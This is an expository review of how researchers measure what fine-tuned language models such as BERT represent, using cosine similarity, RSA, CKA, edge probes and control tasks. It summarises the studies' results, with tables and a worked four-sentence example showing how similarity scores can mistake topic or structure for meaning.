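# Do the representations of fine-tuned language models reflect knowledge, or sentence structure and topic?

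## The question, the terms and the measures

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer recomputes that list using the surrounding tokens, and the model makes its prediction from the last layer's numbers. The representation of a token or sentence at a given layer is the list that the model computes for it there. Many of the early experiments used BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. In BERT's base size, the list has 768 numbers, so a sentence's representation is a point in a 768-dimensional space.

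Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. It changes the model's weights, so the model then represents the same sentence with a different vector. Delbari and Pilehvar (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, fine-tuned BERT and two related models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and plotted the vectors that reach the final classifier. The vectors for pairs from the training data fell into three regions, one for each verdict. The plot showed three of 768 directions, which accounted for about 77% of the variance. The training rewarded only correct verdicts, so the three regions could form whether a model worked out who did what to whom or counted the words that the two sentences share.

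Researchers study these vectors because a model's answers don't fully show what it has learned. A model can reach the right answer by a shortcut, or compute what it needs and still answer wrongly. Delbari and Pilehvar think they found a case of the second kind. On a test of numerical reasoning, their fine-tuned BERT chose the right label for about 43% of the sentence pairs, but a flat boundary fitted to the same vectors separated the classes with 97% accuracy, compared with 52% when they shuffled the labels. They concluded that the encoder (everything below the final classifier) had captured the relevant knowledge but the classifier had failed to use it.

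The vectors differ between the classes, but we can't tell from these results what the difference is. The second sentence of each pair was generated for the test, and a regularity in how the generator worked could separate the classes just as well as arithmetic could.

Researchers often infer what a model knows from its representations. Belinkov (2021) describes the usual reasoning in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review. If a classifier can predict a property from a model's representations, people conclude that the model has learned information relevant to that property. A looser version of the argument compares the representations of two models, or of one model before and after fine-tuning. According to Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, such comparisons are used, among other things, to find out whether different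 models capture the same structures and whether knowledge can pass from one to another. But grammar, wording and topic also shape the representations, and agreement on any of these can raise the similarity score.

### Three tests for knowledge

Philosophers usually reserve "knowledge" for belief that is true and in some way justified. Many machine-learning researchers use the word to mean that a model answers correctly, and Delbari and Pilehvar count cleanly separable classes as evidence of knowledge. A narrower working definition, consisting of three tests, is enough to sort experiments on representations.

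Suppose a model has learned from its fine-tuning data that a certain museum opened in 1931. Some signal in its activations should then be present however the fact is worded, both for "The museum opened in 1931" and for "Visitors first walked through the museum's doors in 1931". The signal should change when the wording stays the same but the fact changes, as in "The museum opened in 1951". The model's answers should also depend on the signal, so if a researcher alters the activations that carry it, the model should give a different year when asked when the museum opened.

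Each test rules out a different explanation for a signal in the model's representations. If the signal disappears when the sentence is reworded, it reflects the phrasing. If it stays the same whether the sentence says a museum opened in 1931 or 1951, it reflects the topic. If it passes both tests but doesn't affect any of the model's answers, the information is merely present in the vector. None of the tests requires the date to be correct, so a model can hold a false date in this sense as firmly as a true one.

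The third test closely resembles one in neuroscience. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) adopt what they call a pragmatic view. They count a pattern of activity as a representation if one can consistently decode the content from it and if intervening on it changes the system's behaviour in the expected way. Almudévar and Ortega are far more permissive and count any variable computed from the input, with or without some randomness, as a representation of that input. Work on language models mostly follows the permissive usage, which is convenient but means that the word "representation" in a paper's title does not imply that the model uses the representation.

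### Similarity scores

The simplest measure is cosine similarity, which compares two vectors u and v from the same space by the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It ignores their lengths, but a component that all vectors have in common affects it. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding 10 to every entry gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), whose cosine is above 0.99, although the difference between the vectors has not changed. A high cosine between two sentences therefore means little until one knows the cosine of two unrelated sentences in the same model.

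Comparing two different models is harder, because unit 12 in one has no particular relation to unit 12 in the other. Neuroscientists had the same difficulty comparing brains with computer models, and *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) proposed the method of that name, RSA, to solve it. A researcher takes n sentences, computes the similarity of each of the n(n−1)/2 pairs inside each model, and uses the correlation between the two lists of similarities as the score. As *Representational geometry* explains, comparing similarities makes it unnecessary to match units one by one.

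One of the two tables need not come from a model. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes tables that express a hypothesis, for instance that stimuli that share a semantic feature should lie close together. Chrupała and Alishahi (2019), in *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, used this idea to separate form from meaning. They built a small language of arithmetic expressions such as ((6+2)−(3+7)), each with a syntax tree and a value (here 8, because the arithmetic is modulo 10). One reference table held the differences in value between expressions, a second the differences in the depth of their trees, and a third the share of tree fragments that two expressions have in common. Two expressions can have the same value but different forms, or the reverse, so a network that tracks one need not match a table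 for the other. For English, they had only a syntax table, and found that BERT matched it better than random networks and simple word counts did, especially in the middle layers.

RSA results don't change when the space is rotated or, with the usual distance measures, rescaled as a whole. With rank correlation, which Nili and colleagues recommend, they depend only on the order of the distances, not their exact sizes. The results also depend on which sentences the researcher chooses.

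The third measure, linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), comes from Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Let X be a matrix with one row for each of n sentences and one column for each unit of the first model, and Y the same for the second. Subtract from every column its mean. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖Y′X‖² / (‖X′X‖ ‖Y′Y‖)

where the prime swaps rows and columns and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Y′X holds, up to a constant, the covariance of every unit in one model with every unit in the other, so the numerator adds up the squares of all these covariances. The denominator brings the result into the range from 0 to 1. Kornblith and colleagues show that the numerator is also what one gets by multiplying, entry by entry, the two tables of dot products between sentences and adding up the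 results. Linear CKA is thus a comparison of similarity tables as well. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, note that it is mathematically equivalent to RSA under suitable centring. In their comparison of 35 vision models the two measures separated families of models almost equally well, while more flexible measures did worse. They warn that similarity measures in general are not interchangeable and can lead to opposite conclusions about which systems are alike.

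Linear CKA is unaffected by rotation, reflection, uniform scaling and any constant shift, but by design it changes when single directions are stretched. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a score unaffected by every invertible linear change gives the same result for any two full-rank representations once there are at least as many units as examples. Such a score would be useless with 768 units and 500 sentences. Because CKA is sensitive to stretching, directions with large variance dominate it, and a few very large activations can inflate it.

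### What a high score can establish

The central question is whether features that account for more of the variance in a representation are also more important. Lampinen and colleagues describe a small network that learned two yes-or-no features of its input, one simple and one complicated, and got both right on inputs it had never seen. In the layer just before the answers, the simple feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the complicated one for around 5%, although both were equally necessary for its answers. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), this network looked very similar to networks that computed only the simple feature and very different from networks that computed only the complicated one. Some networks trained on the same complicated tasks looked less like one another than like networks trained on easier tasks.

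This happens partly because networks usually learn simple features first, and the features learned first take up more of the representation space. The other reason is that a complicated feature allows several internal solutions that no linear map can convert into one another. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), the earlier paper with the full experiments, concludes that comparing representations can overstate or understate how similar two computations are. The experiments mostly used small networks and artificial data, though the same group reports similar biases in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Topic may plausibly behave like the simple feature and who-did-what like the complicated one, but this is a guess that the experiments do not test.

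Almudévar and Ortega call two representations functionally similar for a task if both contain the same information about the right answer, and representationally similar if both contain the same information about the whole input. They prove that representational similarity implies functional similarity for every task whose answer the input determines. The converse fails, because two models can preserve what a task needs but discard different information. The theorem covers only perfect equivalence, so it guarantees nothing about two representations with a CKA of 0.9, which may differ in exactly the information that distinguishes a true statement from a false one. Even perfect equivalence concerns information that an ideal reader could extract, which may differ from what the model's own later layers extract.

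A probe is a narrower test than any of these scores. It is a small classifier, often linear, that a researcher trains on a model's frozen representations to predict a property of the input, such as the tense of a sentence or whether it is true. Training a probe requires labels for that property, whereas cosine similarity, RSA between two models and CKA require neither labels nor fitting. The two kinds of measure can disagree. In an example from Chrupała and Alishahi, a probe may predict sentence length from a representation with high accuracy while RSA against a table of lengths stays low, because the representation also encodes many other properties.

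Belinkov lists two weaknesses of probes. First, a probe may itself learn the task. Probes can predict a good deal even from the features of randomly initialised networks. One control for this is selectivity, the drop in accuracy when arbitrary labels replace the real ones. Second, a successful probe shows that the representation correlates with the property, but not whether the model uses it. The third test addresses that question and requires an intervention.

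### The sentence pairs

Much of the evidence comes from collections of sentence pairs with human labels. In natural language inference (NLI), the label records whether the first sentence, the premise, implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. The Stanford corpus, SNLI, has about 570,000 pairs. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, took photo captions as premises and showed them, without the photos, to about 2,500 crowdworkers. For each caption, a worker wrote one alternative that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing", one worker wrote "Some men are playing a sport" as the entailed sentence. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more people labeled the pair, and it received a final label if at least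 three of the five labels matched, which happened for 98% of these pairs. All five matched for 58%.

The labels depend on a convention about whether the two sentences refer to the same things. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both are about the same boat. Bowman and colleagues therefore had both sentences describe one scene.

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, repeated the procedure with premises from ten kinds of text, including fiction, government documents and telephone conversations. The resulting dataset, MultiNLI or MNLI, has 433,000 pairs. In one pair, the premise is "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the second sentence is "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy". The sentences share a topic but only one word, "I". The final label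 is neutral, though one annotator chose entailment.

Williams and colleagues argue that the only difficult thing NLI requires of a system is a thorough representation of what sentences mean. If that were also true of the datasets, a model would have to represent meaning to score well on them. Their own baselines give reason to doubt this. One baseline represented each sentence as the sum of its word vectors, which discards word order, and it reached 80.6% accuracy on SNLI. Their best model, which was close to the state of the art at the time, reached 86.7%. On MNLI the gap was a little wider, 64.8% against 72.3% on the kinds of text that the training set covered. So a system could achieve most of the accuracy while representing "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor" identically.

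SICK is smaller, with about 10,000 sentence pairs, but each pair has two labels. In *A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models*, Marelli, Menini and colleagues (2014) had crowdworkers rate how related the two sentences are in meaning, on a five-point scale, and also choose among entailment, contradiction and neutral. Having both labels is useful because two sentences can be closely related and still contradict each other, as in the invented pair "A man is playing a guitar" and "A man is not playing a guitar". Bowman and colleagues caution that the partly automatic construction of SICK introduced some spurious patterns.

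Semantic textual similarity (STS) uses only a graded score. Human raters score each pair of sentences from 0, for no overlap in meaning, to 5, for nearly identical content. "A plane is taking off" and "An aeroplane is taking off", again an invented pair, would score at or near 5. The common test set is the STS Benchmark, or STS-B, which *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (2017) selected from the English data of a series of competitions held between 2012 and 2017. *One Model to Rule them all* (2017) points out that the score takes no account of features such as negation, so entailment labels and similarity scores complement each other.

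### Four sentences

A very small case shows how the measures and the sentences interact. Take these four:

- A: The doctor visited the lawyer.
- B: The lawyer was visited by the doctor.
- C: The lawyer visited the doctor.
- D: The pilot thanked the farmer.

Sentences A and B describe the same event in different grammar. C uses the same words and grammar as A but reverses the roles. D has the same grammar as A and C but is about other people. The four sentences form six pairs, and each pair gets a 1 (match) or a 0 (no match) for each of meaning, topic and structure.

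| Pair | Same meaning | Same topic | Same structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AC | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AD | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| BC | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| BD | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CD | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If a model tracks only topic, its similarities are the middle column, which RSA correlates with the meaning column. The two columns have means of 1/2 and 1/6, and both are 1 in only one of the six rows, so their covariance is 1/6 − 1/12 = 1/12. Dividing by the standard deviations, 0.50 and 0.37, gives a correlation of 0.45. If a model tracks only structure, its similarities are never 1 in the same row as the meaning column, so the covariance is −1/12 and the correlation is −0.45.

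In many papers a score of 0.45 would count as moderate evidence of meaning, yet the topic model does not distinguish who visited whom. On an easier set without sentence C, only the pairs AB, AD and BD remain, the columns for topic and meaning are identical, and the topic model scores a perfect 1.

The negative score for structure is no more reliable, because it also depends on the choice of sentences. If B is replaced with "The physician visited the attorney" and D with "The farmer was thanked by the pilot", the same pairs still match in meaning and in topic, but the structure column now equals the topic column, so the model that tracks only structure also scores 0.45. On the original four sentences, a model that adds topic and structure in equal parts scores 0 and rates A and C, the pair with the roles reversed, as the closest.

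Linear CKA behaves a little differently because it has no negative values. Suppose each model gives the same vector to all the sentences it treats as alike, and orthogonal vectors to different groups. Linear CKA with a model that tracks meaning is then 0.65 for the topic model and 0.28 for the structure model. Even the structure model scores as somewhat similar to the meaning model, although it separates the paraphrases A and B and groups A with its role-reversed version, C.

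When there are only four sentences, we can write out the columns for meaning, topic and structure and see which of them a score reflects. Nobody has the full columns for a real model and thousands of sentences, and people usually infer directly from similar representations that the models share knowledge.

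## BERT before and after fine-tuning: what probes registered

By 2019, researchers knew a good deal about what BERT encodes after pretraining but much less about how fine-tuning changes it. Probes could recover features such as parts of speech and grammatical relations from the pretrained model. Fine-tuned models, however, often reached their answers by shortcuts, such as counting the words that two sentences share. Either fine-tuning had erased the grammatical information, or the models still had it but did not rely on it. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020) investigates these two possibilities.

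They fine-tuned separate copies of the 12-layer BERT on three tasks. One copy learned to label the sentence pairs of MNLI. Another learned to answer questions from SQuAD, a set of over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages in which the answer is always a stretch of the passage. The last learned dependency parsing, the task of finding the word that each word in a sentence depends on. In "The doctor visited the lawyer", for example, "doctor" depends on "visited" as its subject. Parsing served as a contrast because earlier work suggested that pretrained BERT already contained most of the information needed for it.

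### Grammar after fine-tuning

Their main tool was edge probing, a set of tests in which a probe receives the vectors for one or two stretches of a sentence, but not the sentence itself, and predicts a grammatical label. *Can Edge Probing Tests Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?* (Ray Choudhury, Bhutani and Augenstein, 2021) gives the example "the Met is closing soon". For a model that ignores capitals, "met" could be a museum or the past tense of "meet", and only the neighbouring words show which. If a probe labels it a noun from its vector alone, the reasoning goes, the vector must contain information from those neighbours. Other edge probes predict which phrase names the agent of a verb (semantic roles), or whether two phrases refer to the same person (coreference).

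Merchant and colleagues froze each fine-tuned model, trained new edge probes on it, and compared its scores with those of BERT before fine-tuning. They also probed a BERT with random weights. The table shows five of their eight tests. Pretrained BERT's scores are given as F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed and wrong labels, and the other columns show the difference from those scores in points.

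| Test | Pretrained BERT | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.5 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 | −13.6 |
| Phrase types | 84.4 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 | −24.1 |
| Semantic roles | 92.9 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 | −15.0 |
| Coreference | 95.7 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −6.2 |
| Relations between nouns | 79.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 | −40.5 |

Scores varied by about 0.7 points between fine-tuning runs, so many of these changes are close to noise. The clearest gain was 4.4 points on phrase types, after training on parsing, which needs similar information. Merchant and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning leaves most grammatical information in place, and that models that rely on shortcuts do so even though they have better features available.

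The design favours a finding of stability because the probe could draw on a learned mixture of all the layers, so it would find the grammar as long as some layer kept it. This suited the study's question of whether the model as a whole retains the information, but it does not show whether the information reaches the last layer, which the model's own classifier uses.

They checked individual layers with a structural probe, which looks for a matrix B that turns distances between word vectors into distances in the parse tree. For words i and j with vectors hᵢ and hⱼ, it fits

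d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

to the number of steps between the two words in the tree. In "The doctor visited the lawyer", both nouns are one step from "visited" and therefore two steps from each other. The probe worked better on the parsing model from about layer 5 upwards. On the MNLI and SQuAD models its results hardly changed, apart from a small drop in the last layer.

A property can also stay recoverable but become harder to extract. To test for this, Merchant and colleagues used a minimum description length probe, which measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. The number goes up if a probe needs more examples to learn the task. They found very little change on most tests, and the only significant result was that training on parsing made the matching probe task easier to learn.

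### Which layers changed

Fine-tuning must change something in BERT, because the model does much worse on a new task if its weights stay frozen. To locate the change, Merchant and colleagues used RSA to compare each layer of a fine-tuned model with the same layer of pretrained BERT on a sample of 5,000 tokens. RSA can pick up signals that are irrelevant to a model's behaviour, so they pretrained BERT from scratch three times, fine-tuned each version and averaged the results.

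The lower layers barely changed. In the MNLI model, even the second-to-last layer had a similarity score of 0.84 with pretrained BERT. The SQuAD model stayed close to pretrained BERT through layer 7 and then diverged, while the parsing model diverged as early as layers 4 and 5.

RSA does not show whether a change matters for the task, so the researchers also ran two experiments on the layers. First, they froze the lower layers and fine-tuned only the upper ones. MNLI accuracy held up until the freeze reached the last two layers, while SQuAD scores fell once three or fewer layers could change. They then fine-tuned shortened versions of BERT. Three layers were enough for accuracy comparable to the full model on MNLI and five for SQuAD, while parsing needed more. They took this to suggest that fairly shallow processing can resolve most MNLI examples, which fits the earlier finding that a sum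 of word vectors achieves most of the same accuracy.

Parsing required the deepest changes of the three tasks, which is odd because probes had suggested that pretrained BERT already encodes much of a sentence's parse. Merchant and colleagues suspect that building a whole tree takes extra layers, but they haven't confirmed this. Whatever the reason, the size of a change in RSA is a poor guide to how much new information a model has acquired. A shallow change doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned little, because "shallow" only describes where the representations changed. A model might learn one crude rule or a great many facts in its top two layers.

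The score of 0.84 is also hard to interpret. The items compared were single tokens, and both models represent the words themselves, so part of the agreement may come from word identity alone. Word identity can't explain all of it, since the parsing model's score dropped with the same kind of input.

Fine-tuning also changed the MNLI and SQuAD models' representations more on examples from their own datasets than on Wikipedia sentences. The dataset examples were pairs of texts and the Wikipedia inputs were single sentences, so the format could have produced this difference. Merchant and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with only the premise or only the question, and found similar trends. This rules out the pair format as the cause, but each dataset also has its own topics and style, and the comparison does not separate their effects from the task's.

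Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, found a related pattern with CKA. They compared the layers within fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa and ALBERT, two relatives of BERT, across twelve language-understanding tasks. Earlier layers resembled one another, as did later layers, but the two groups had little similarity to each other. Phang and colleagues could discard the top few layers without hurting performance, even without further training. The later layers seem to add little for these tasks, at least once fine-tuning is complete.

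Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar showed in *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models* (Findings of ACL, 2022) that probe results also depend on how many examples a model was fine-tuned on. Larger datasets mainly affected the higher layers, and the number of weight updates explained this better than the variety of examples did. This makes it harder to rank tasks by how deeply they change a model. Merchant and colleagues trained their parser for 20 passes over its data rather than the standard few, and their datasets differed in size, so part of the difference between their three models could come from the amount of training.

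### How the classes move apart

*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) examined how representations are arranged in space, whereas RSA and CKA give one number per pair of layers. Its method, DirectProbe, sorts labelled representations into non-overlapping clusters that each contain a single label. If there is one cluster per label, a simple linear classifier can separate the labels. If there are more clusters than labels, at least one label occupies several separate regions.

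In a very small BERT with two layers, the representations for a part-of-speech task formed 3,936 clusters before fine-tuning and 20 afterwards. A probe's accuracy rose only from 90.8% to 91.7%, so a flexible probe could already recover almost as much from the far more complicated arrangement. On a task with 50 categories of question, the same model went from 399 clusters to 51, and accuracy rose more, from 68% to 84%.

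In the 12-layer BERT, the labels for four of the five tasks were linearly separable before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning pushed them further apart. The clusters largely kept their relative positions. Even in the higher layers, the distances between them had a correlation of more than 0.5 with the distances in the pretrained model. The greater separation may help explain the block of similar late layers that Phang and colleagues saw, because the distances between well-separated classes account for much of the variance, and CKA gives most weight to high-variance directions.

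Zhou and Srikumar also tested how fine-tuning on one task affects probing results for another. They probed for the function of prepositions, which requires different labels for different uses of a preposition. Part-of-speech tagging conflicts with this task because it gives every preposition the same label.

| Fine-tuned on | Average change in distance to the nearest other label | Probe accuracy on preposition function |
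|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 87.75% |
| Preposition function | +5.29 | 89.58% |
| Preposition role (a similar task) | +1.02 | 88.53% |
| Parts of speech | −1.68 | 83.24% |

So probe scores do fall when fine-tuning works against the property being probed. Zhou and Srikumar say that fine-tuning injects or removes task-related information by adjusting these distances, but "removes" may be too strong. In their analysis, the preposition functions remained linearly separable even after fine-tuning on parts of speech, although a probe trained to distinguish them generalised less well to new examples.

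### When a probe score changes

Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) probed whole sentences rather than words and phrases, and compared BERT with RoBERTa and ALBERT. Their paper, *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, was published at the same workshop as Merchant and colleagues' paper. One probe had to detect whether two neighbouring words had swapped places, as in "The doctor the visited lawyer". One of the fine-tuning tasks was CoLA, in which a model judges whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. If training on CoLA teaches the model any syntax, it should improve the word-order probe's accuracy.

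Fine-tuning did seem to add information about word order. In the upper half of the network, probe accuracy rose by 4.7 points for BERT, 5.4 for RoBERTa and 3.4 for ALBERT. But these probes used only the vector of a marker token at the start of the sentence, which also feeds the classifier during fine-tuning. When Mosbach and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the tokens instead, the gains shrank to 1.5, 1.7 and 0.7 points. The fine-tuned marker token also did not do significantly better than the same average taken from the model before fine-tuning. Most of the information about word order was already spread across the sentence's tokens, and fine-tuning had moved some of it into the marker token, where the classifier could use it.

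To check this explanation, they measured how RoBERTa's marker token spreads its attention. Attention lets one token's vector take in information from others, and its entropy is highest when a token draws equally on the whole sentence. After fine-tuning on CoLA, the marker token's entropy rose sharply in the last three layers. It changed little in a model they had fine-tuned on the average of all token vectors, where no single token had to represent the whole sentence.

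Training on SST-2, a task of judging whether film reviews are positive or negative, had the opposite effect on the word-order probe. Accuracy in the upper layers fell by 4.6 to 7.2 points with the marker token and by 2.7 to 4.9 with the average. Forgetting is a natural explanation, since this task may require little information about word order, but Mosbach and colleagues do not draw that conclusion. They found that the fine-tuned models had become worse at predicting missing words, more so after SST-2 than after CoLA, and traced the damage to the last layers. This confirms that the representations changed a good deal. But the probes were linear, and information that a linear probe can no longer extract may still be present in another form.

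### Control tasks and selectivity

Belinkov's warning that a probe may itself learn the task applies to all these comparisons. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced selectivity to measure how much of this goes on. For parts of speech, it works as follows:

1. Give every distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag. "Doctor" might become an adverb and "visited" a noun.
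2. Relabel the whole corpus accordingly, so that "doctor" counts as an adverb wherever it occurs.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same vectors with these labels, and measure its accuracy on the test text.
4. Subtract this accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. High control accuracy means the probe could have memorised the real tags in the same way. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), which still uses the method, gives the example of a probe that learns that "walk" is a verb without learning anything about the word's role in a sentence.

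The shuffled labels that Delbari and Pilehvar used are a weaker control for memorisation, because shuffling breaks every link between input and label, including the link between a word and its usual label. A control task gives each word a consistent label, so it also detects a probe that memorises words.

With common settings, Hewitt and Liang found that a probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the random tags, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. On ELMo, a language model that came out shortly before BERT, a linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. Its accuracy on parts of speech was higher on the first layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest this is because word identity is easier to read from that layer and probes use it as a substitute for grammar, not because the layer represents parts of speech better.

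This matters for fine-tuning because two opposite changes can leave a probe's score unchanged. If training makes word identity harder to recover but grammatical role easier, a probe that uses both could score the same as before. Selectivity would still rise, because accuracy on the control task, which depends on word identity alone, would fall.

According to *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), control tasks remove the ambiguity of language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The best possible model for such a task memorises the training vocabulary and guesses the most common tag for any new word. Control accuracy therefore measures how well a probe can memorise words, and memorising may not help in the same way on real text. So a selectivity of 4.5 does not mean that only 4.5 of the original 97.3 points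 come from grammar.

Another way to check a test is to run it on a model that cannot have the ability being tested. Kodner and Gupta (2020) did this in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models* for a method in which researchers train a language model on sentences from a grammatical template, then see whether it can tell such sentences from superficially similar ones with different syntax. Earlier work had obtained positive results with neural networks. Kodner and Gupta reproduced them with an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the few words before it and has no representation of sentence structure, and with a network trained on scrambled sentences. Passing the test therefore can't show that a model represents syntax.

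### Question answering and the biased probes

Ray Choudhury and colleagues raised this kind of doubt about fine-tuned models. Someone who answers questions about a passage has to work out who did what, and which man "he" refers to. If BERT does the same, learning to answer questions should improve its edge-probing scores. To test this, they fine-tuned BERT on four question-answering datasets. They also tried to make it worse by training it on two of these datasets with random noun phrases in place of the answers, so that it could learn only false correlations.

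Two of the datasets were SQuAD and HotpotQA, whose questions are meant to require combining several facts. The results for these were as follows.

| Fine-tuning data | Question-answering F1 | Semantic roles | Coreference | Parts of speech | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81.1 | 81.2 | 96.1 | 93.0 |
| SQuAD | 81.9 | 79.9 | 81.2 | 95.3 | 92.4 |
| SQuAD, random answers | 7.4 | 74.8 | 78.9 | 91.7 | 86.8 |
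| HotpotQA | 77.0 | 77.7 | 80.2 | 94.3 | 90.9 |
| HotpotQA, random answers | 12.5 | 74.0 | 79.5 | 92.0 | 86.2 |

When BERT was fine-tuned on correct answers, its edge-probing scores rose by at most 1.1 points on any test with any of the four datasets. When it was fine-tuned on random answers, the scores fell by about 2 to 7 points, a small loss compared with the collapse in question answering. Ray Choudhury and colleagues consider the scores surprisingly stable in both cases.

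This is a little overstated for the random answers. The standard deviation between runs was at most 1.5 points, so most of these drops are real. It is also unclear why grammar would decline as steeply as question answering, since a model that learns to pick random noun phrases still has to identify where they begin and end. The lack of gains after normal training is stronger evidence that something is wrong, although a model might also answer the questions without using grammar.

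To address that objection, they used Quoref, a dataset whose questions are meant to require coreference. In one passage, a hitman called Frankie Bono appears, and later "he" goes to buy a revolver from Big Ralph. The question asks for the first name of the person who buys the revolver. Some Quoref questions can still be answered without coreference, so they removed those that a simple rule could answer by finding the sentence most like the question and picking a name of the right type. They also replaced the pronouns with random strings and removed any question that a model could still answer. This second filter removed 56% of the questions.

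On the remaining questions, the fully fine-tuned model had an F1 of 38.4, compared with 6.8 for a model with a frozen BERT, where only the added question-answering layer was trained. If the questions need coreference, the fine-tuned BERT should encode it better. But the coreference probe scored 83.1 on the fine-tuned BERT and 81.7 on the frozen one, a difference within the variation between runs.

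Ray Choudhury and colleagues then looked at the data used to train and test the probes. Many test items also occurred in the training set. A rule that used no vectors, but looked up an item's training label and otherwise guessed according to how common each label was, scored 88.7 on parts of speech, 78.1 on coreference and 73.3 on named entities. In the coreference data, the correct answer was "no" for 78.3% of the pairs, so a classifier that always answered "no" would come within 3 points of BERT's 81.2.

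Their correction was to score the easy and hard items separately. For most tests, an item counted as easy if the lookup rule could solve it. This exposed larger losses in the models that had done worst. On named entities, one fine-tuned model had dropped 6.9 points overall but 12.5 on the hard items. For coreference they separated the items by label instead, with the "no" pairs as the easy ones and the "yes" pairs as the hard ones. The best fine-tuned model, which had trained on Quoref, then differed from pretrained BERT by −1.22 points on the "no" pairs and +13.27 on the "yes" pairs. Weighting these by how common the labels are gives the overall change:

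0.783 × (−1.22) + 0.217 × 13.27 ≈ +1.9

So a 13-point gain on the pairs that do refer to the same thing had appeared as an overall gain of under 2 points. The worst model lost 14.7 points on these pairs but only 2.3 overall.

This explains well how a biased test can hide a change, but it is weaker evidence that fine-tuning taught BERT coreference. When the team first divided the coreference items by the lookup rule, as for the other tests, most of the improvement was on the easy items (+4.5 points, against +0.5 on the hard ones). The expected pattern appeared only after they divided the items by label. A probe that had become more likely to answer "yes" would also gain on the "yes" pairs and lose on the "no" pairs. The small overall gain is some evidence against this explanation, but it is about the size of the variation between runs. No fine-tuned model improved on semantic roles or parts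 of speech, so only coreference supports the claim that scores move as expected after correcting for the bias.

A control task that randomly assigns "yes" or "no" to each distinct pair of phrases might have helped here, because it would directly test whether the probe memorises pairs. Ray Choudhury and colleagues argue that one can't build a control task for a test with only two labels, because the control would just swap "yes" and "no". That seems true only if every label changes in the same way, which random assignment avoids.

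Two years later, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 edge-probing datasets and found the same repetition in almost all of them. They removed the test items that a probe could answer from memory and compared pretrained models with randomly initialised ones. In one part-of-speech dataset, a linear probe on pretrained BERT still reached 82% on the remaining items, while a probe on random BERT reached 17%. On the full test set the two scores were much closer, at roughly 97% and 62%, calculated from the reported drops. By their count, though, a probe could answer 98% of the items in this dataset from memory, so the corrected scores come from a small and probably unusual remainder.

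The correction did not help everywhere. In a test of whether one word depends grammatically on another, the linear probe did almost as well on random BERT as on the pretrained model (63% against 64%). Ray Choudhury and Kalra's results support the claim that repeated items inflate probe scores. They left fine-tuned models to future work, so their results don't show how much grammar BERT gains or loses in fine-tuning.

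### What follows from an unchanged score

An unchanged probe score is stronger evidence when the score had more room to fall. In Merchant and colleagues' test of relations between nouns, a random BERT scored 40 points below the pretrained one, while the fine-tuned models stayed within 2.5 points. This is good evidence that fine-tuning did not erase whatever the probe uses for that task. On coreference, the random BERT was only 6 points behind. An unchanged score there is much less informative, because a model that had lost everything it learned in pretraining would still have scored close to 90.

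Small improvements are easy to miss for the same reason. In the coreference data of Ray Choudhury and colleagues, a 7-point gain on the "yes" pairs would raise the overall score by only 1.5 points, less than the variation of about 1.7 points between runs of the frozen model. Reporting accuracy for each label, removing repeated items and adding a control task would make a finding of no change more convincing without requiring a new kind of probe.

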